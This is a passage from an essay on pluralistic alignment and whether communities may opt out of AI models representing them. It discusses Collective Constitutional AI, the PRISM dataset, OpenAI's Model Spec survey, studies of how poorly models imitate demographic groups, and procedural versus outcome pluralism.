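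Some material, such as a restricted ceremony or a community archive's recordings of other people, is not one member's to give. The objection to publishing either would be just as strong if an outsider did it, so the objection doesn't depend on a duty of loyalty to the group. Inherited material falls between this and what a member may give alone. A man who has his grandmother's songs on an old cassette may have as good a claim to them as anyone alive, but his sister, who wants them kept in the family, may have an equally good one.

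AI makes individual dissent more consequential because a synthetic voice like the Waikato-Maniapoto one needs few recordings. One willing speaker could supply a company with a voice that many others would recognise as their own. A community that punished the speaker would be doing what Kymlicka warns against. It would be better to require the company to get the community's agreement before marketing the result as the voice of that people. The speaker could still sell the recordings, but the company could not present the speaker's signature as the community's consent. If the community refused, the speaker might get a lower price or lose the sale.

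## Alignment with many groups' values and a group's right to stay out

Bodies that consent for a group, such as the Sámi health committee, mostly handle requests for blood, health records or recordings. AI developers also collect opinions, including people's views on which of a model's answers are good. Some developers use these opinions to build models that serve people with conflicting values, which is called pluralistic alignment. Groups left out of standard models may have the most to gain from it. But developers need data on a group's values, and if the group declines to supply any, the model may still be used to represent it.

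### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Developers commonly train a model towards answers people prefer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They define three other targets.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether assisted dying should be legal, the model would lay out the main positions without choosing one.

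A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a perspective that somebody selects, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a single value. Its response should follow from that perspective, or at least be consistent with it. For example, a Catholic school might steer a model towards Catholic teaching.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should express it about 70% of the time. Researchers want this mainly for simulating surveys and populations.

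All three depend on first learning how people's preferences differ, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by surveying a population, grouping similar responses and setting a minimum level of support. Steering requires a list of permitted perspectives and a way to check that an answer is faithful to the selected perspective. Matching a distribution requires a target population whose answers the developer knows.

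Supplying this evidence doesn't guarantee that the model will include a small group's views. Suppose an answer needs 10% support to count as reasonable. If a group is a tenth of the population, and 80% of its members favour an answer that nobody else does, that answer has 8% support and the model leaves it out. Steering avoids this by giving the group its own perspective, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broadly defined perspective can hide differences among the people it is supposed to represent.

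### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public propose principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample of 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never come across generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it.

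Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had written 21 statements to start the process, and they later removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that a written principle could not put into effect, which left 275 statements.

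A program then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 98% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.69 and fails, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74 and passes. They rewrote the statements they kept as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." During training, a model used these instructions to pick one answer from each pair, and its choices replaced some of the human ratings.

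The finished model matched one trained on Anthropic's own principles in tests of language and maths, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. About half the ideas in the public's and Anthropic's principles overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair, because Huang and colleagues chose the scoring formula to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. But the formula protects only the two groups that emerged from the votes, and these do not necessarily correspond to any community. A people that makes up 1% of Americans would have had about ten members in the sample. The average participant voted on roughly one in seven of the 275 statements, so only one or two of those ten would have voted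 on any given statement.

The participants also had no say over what Anthropic did next. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) call such projects consultative because people provide input but have no power over the final model. They report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

### PRISM and OpenAI's survey

Collective Constitutional AI merged everyone's views into one set of rules, whereas Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) kept each person's ratings separate in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research participants. Each person first answered a survey about their background and values, and could describe their ethnicity and religion in it in their own words.

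Participants then held about six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about a subject that divided people in their community or country. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the one they rated highest. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The study produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and every rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it.

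The profiles let a developer work out what religious participants, for example, preferred and steer a model accordingly. Each participant gave informed consent and could decline to state any demographic detail. But they consented as individuals, which does not authorise anyone to treat a few members' ratings as the view of their whole group. The sample was also small for that purpose, leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and included only English speakers. Kirk and colleagues also found that participants disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, with widely spread ratings that averaged 54 out of 100.

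OpenAI ran a similar exercise to test its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. A model that applied the Spec to the same answers agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, but did not check the final proposals with the participants. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in this kind of public feedback.

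OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers that people ranked, and acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Survey researchers have known for decades that pre-selected options can greatly affect what a poll seems to show, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes. Someone who thought a model should not discuss their people's ceremonies at all could say so in the written explanation, but still had to rank four answers. None of the three projects appears to have asked a community's own institutions whether the community wanted to take part.

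### The right to opt out

Stanford researchers Ziems, Zhao and colleagues observe in a May 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that many communities, particularly Indigenous ones, do not want developers to collect their data and opinions for training AI. The researchers tell developers to respect the right of groups "to opt out of technological representation entirely", even when the developers aim to represent everybody.

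The review does not explain what opting out entirely would involve. It could range from a developer leaving the group's opinions out of its data to its models never mentioning the group, which would be as hard to defend as a general veto over depiction. It seems more defensible for a model to report what the group's members and institutions have said in public, but not attribute invented opinions to the group.

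In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model, which has no class, race or nationality of its own, might approach impartiality by combining the standpoints of many people who do. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere". If that is right, each group that withholds its views makes the model slightly less fair to everybody, which is a reason against opting out. But Neuman also warns that one moderate answer can conceal clusters of people whose values are incompatible. A group might reasonably doubt that contributing to such an answer would do it much good.

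### When a model answers for a group that refused

Suppose that a population of 1,000 includes a community of 100. On some question, 80% of the community favours a particular answer, compared with 30% of the other 900 people. A model that matched the whole population would give that answer

(100 × 80% + 900 × 30%) / 1,000 = 35%

of the time. If the community refuses to supply its opinions, the developer has only the other 900 to go on, and the target falls to 30%.

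| | True figure | Developer's figure after the refusal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| The community, if inferred from everyone else | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The first error equals the community's share of the population multiplied by the gap in opinion, so here it is 10% × 50 points, or 5 points. If the community were 1% of the population, the error would be half a point, which no developer would notice. The second error does not shrink with the community. If a user asks the model to answer as a member and it relies on what everyone else thinks, it may be wrong by 50 points.

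It could also do better, for instance by drawing on interviews members gave years ago, or worse, by drawing on outsiders' stereotypes. A partial refusal creates a different problem. If 20 members answer the survey despite the community's decision, and half of them favour the answer, the developer will put the community's support at 50%. That estimate is still 30 points off, but it looks more trustworthy because it came from members.

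A community's refusal may even encourage developers to guess at its values, because it makes direct observations of them sparse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers represent people through labels such as nationality, through recorded judgements, or, when direct observations are sparse, through values inferred by a model. It cautions that limited evidence can produce artificial differences between people.

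Refusing to supply opinions protects a group from misrepresentation only if the model also declines to speak for it. The model would turn down requests to answer as a member of the group or to estimate what share of members would agree with something. It could still summarise a statement from the group's council, giving the date and source. A developer could write this rule into the principles it trains the model on, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model could train the rule out.

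Standard tests would penalise a model that declines to speak for a group. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the comparison model, by two to three percentage points. They think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. A test that counts declining as a failure to represent people will push developers towards models that answer for everyone.

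### How well models speak for groups

A community that refuses to be imitated by AI models might object even to accurate imitations, but inaccurate ones would also misrepresent it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how accurately models imitate groups, using 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. In the summer of 2023, the researchers gave four models, including GPT-4, the same identities and collected 100 answers for each.

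They then measured whether each model's answers were closer to what members said or to outsiders' imitations. One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, identity made little difference.

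Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely state their identity in what they write online, so a phrase like "a blind person" may well come from someone sighted. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which discourages variety. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or its predecessor tended to cover only three points, while human answers were more varied on almost every measure. Increasing the randomness of the output did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

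Replacing a group label with a typical name often brought the imitations of Black men and women closer to what members said. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit from names and from an interview format in five open-weight models. The models produced the most stereotyped self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters, and sometimes responded to English requests for Hispanic characters in another language. Names cannot help every group, since no surname indicates that somebody is blind or non-binary. They also make a group's refusal harder to carry out, because a developer can recognise a request that names the group but may miss one that gives only a surname.

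### Tests on newer models

Models do not seem to have improved at imitating groups since 2023, at least when researchers compare the results with real surveys, though they have improved greatly at most other tasks.

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested eight models against 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey of American opinion. They wanted to know whether a model told that someone is both Black and Republican uses both facts. They first recorded how the model's answers differed from those of real respondents when it was given each label alone. If the model used both labels, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the two sets of errors added together. In 75% to 82% of cases, they were closer to the errors for one label alone.

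Chance affects that figure, so it needs a baseline. By their estimate for one of the models, a single label would come out ahead 40% of the time even if the model combined both perfectly, and 84% of the time if it always ignored one. The observed rates are close to the second number. GPT-5.5 scored 79% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 78%, though on only two of the 15 survey rounds. Telling a model to consider both identities did not help. The models were most likely to drop race and religion, which influenced real people's opinions the most. The surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and cover one country, but the result is discouraging for an Indigenous or religious community that hopes a model will represent its members as people who also have politics, ages and incomes.

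*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the profiles of 640 imaginary South Korean citizens. Answering as each citizen, the models chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. Their answers differed from real opinion by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. GPT-6-sol also did no better than chance at identifying which of two groups, such as older and younger people, was more favourable to a position. It was right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

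The models also made people too alike. On the original questionnaire, two imaginary citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real ones. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the results. These were large groups whose opinions pollsters publish. A model has much less information about a small people that has refused to answer surveys, and outsiders have no way to tell how wrong the model is.

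Jang and colleagues think such simulations may be better at bringing out arguments than at representing a public. This suggests a compromise for a group that does not want to be imitated, since a model can present an argument without claiming that any group holds it. But a people whose thinking about a river has influenced the debate may want to be credited for it.

A model may also contain more information about groups than its answers reveal. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, August 2026) examined two families of small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Mistral's internal representations of different groups partly reflected how much the groups' real opinions differ, but replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its answers by less than 2% of the size of their error. Estimates read directly from one internal component were 21% to 31% closer to the surveys than the model's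 answers, although they contained almost no information about how groups ranked on a particular question. Much larger models may not work the same way. If they do, the owner of a model that declines to speak for a group could still extract an estimate of the group's opinions from it.

### Who decides the categories

A community could contribute opinions and still have no say over the questions it is asked. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. *Outcome pluralism* means a system produces varied answers or reflects varied preferences. Sorensen and colleagues' three forms are all outcome pluralism. *Procedural pluralism* means the people affected have authority over the system's categories, what counts as evidence, and later changes.

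One of Mushkani's cases is a project Mushkani also worked on, which aimed to generate pictures of inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers trained an image generator on the majority's choices. People preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's more often than not, but they also frequently judged two pictures equally good.

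The communities helped to create the categories, which is much more participation than most AI projects allow. Mushkani worries that the next step, training on which picture wins, loses the reasons behind neutral votes. A neutral vote might mean that two pictures are equal, that a bench helps one person and blocks another's wheelchair, or that nobody can judge safety from a picture. Mushkani suggests keeping a separate score for each criterion and treating neutral votes as information.

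In steering, too, the developer or a survey designer usually decides that "Hispanic" or "Indigenous Australian" is a perspective a model can adopt. A group may be willing to share its opinions but object to the label a developer gives them. It cannot express that objection if its only choices are to take part or stay out.

Mushkani distinguishes several powers that people often group together as participation. Consultation lets people speak, and co-design gives them influence over categories. A right of appeal obliges a named person to answer an objection. A right to pause or veto lets people stop a release or a particular use under conditions set beforehand. A second project used volunteers' ratings to predict how inclusive a city's streets are. The resulting maps could stigmatise a neighbourhood, so Mushkani recommends letting community partners decide whether to publish them.

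Mushkani acknowledges that participation becomes a burden when communities work unpaid or face one consultation after another, and recommends paying them, translating materials and limiting what each process has to decide. A small community might reasonably refuse just because it would rather spend its time on other things. Mushkani's framework comes from interviews and from case studies in which Mushkani took part, so there is no evidence yet that it improves anything.

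### Whether a veto freezes a group's identity

Peter and Devlin stress that cultures change and that people within a community continually argue over them. This is a problem for vetoes, because whoever holds one can make the current majority's or leaders' view the official position. A developer then has every incentive to accept that position and stop listening to the rest of the community. A refusal made in 2026 might still bind a model in 2040, when most of the people who refused have changed their minds or died.

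The objection is strong against a body that dictates what a model may say about its people, but much weaker against one that only asks that the model not make up their opinions. Under the second arrangement, members can still argue in their own newspapers, and the model can report that they disagree. Imitation is more likely than such a request to freeze an identity, since a model learns from old text and tends to repeat what is most common in it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, asked to speak as a Black woman, began answers with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey".

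A refusal should expire unless the community renews it. For the Sámi, each election to a Sámi parliament would be a natural time to reconsider, but groups without an elected body have no such occasion.

### Members who use the model

The more practical objection is that refusal hurts members who use AI themselves. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model tied to one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them. If a community keeps its opinions out of a model, its members may get advice suited to other people.

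In the worked example, though, contributing to the overall average would hardly help the community. The model would give the answer most members favour 35% of the time instead of 30%, while 80% of members favour it. By refusing, the community would mainly lose a version of the model steered to its own views. Even that version would suit only some members. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would be wrong for the 20% who disagree.

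A member of a group can instead tell the model what they personally value. They then consent as an individual and need not represent anyone else. A woman who wants advice on caring for her father could explain that her family expects to make such decisions together, and the model could help without generalising about her people. Ziems and colleagues warn that a model adapted to one person may reinforce what that person already believes, but a model adapted to a group may do the same.

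Individual instructions work only if users know what the model is likely to get wrong, and the people it serves worst may be the least used to correcting it. Some help also depends on shared knowledge rather than opinions. A Muslim patient who asks about fasting with diabetes needs an answer that accounts for the religious exemptions for illness, which scholars have published. A community can refuse to supply its opinions and still leave such material available. If it also withdraws its published teachings, its own members will get worse answers.

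The design of the system also affects how much control a community has to give up. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two ways to produce several perspectives. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, connects a general model to smaller ones, each trained for a particular community, and another model summarises their output. The newer method trains a single small model to give all the perspectives, which is simpler to run. Under the earlier method, a community could in principle train its own model, keep it on its own computer, offer it to members and disconnect it from everyone else's system. The newer method leaves no separate part to remove, because the community's perspective is mixed into the same parameters as all the others.
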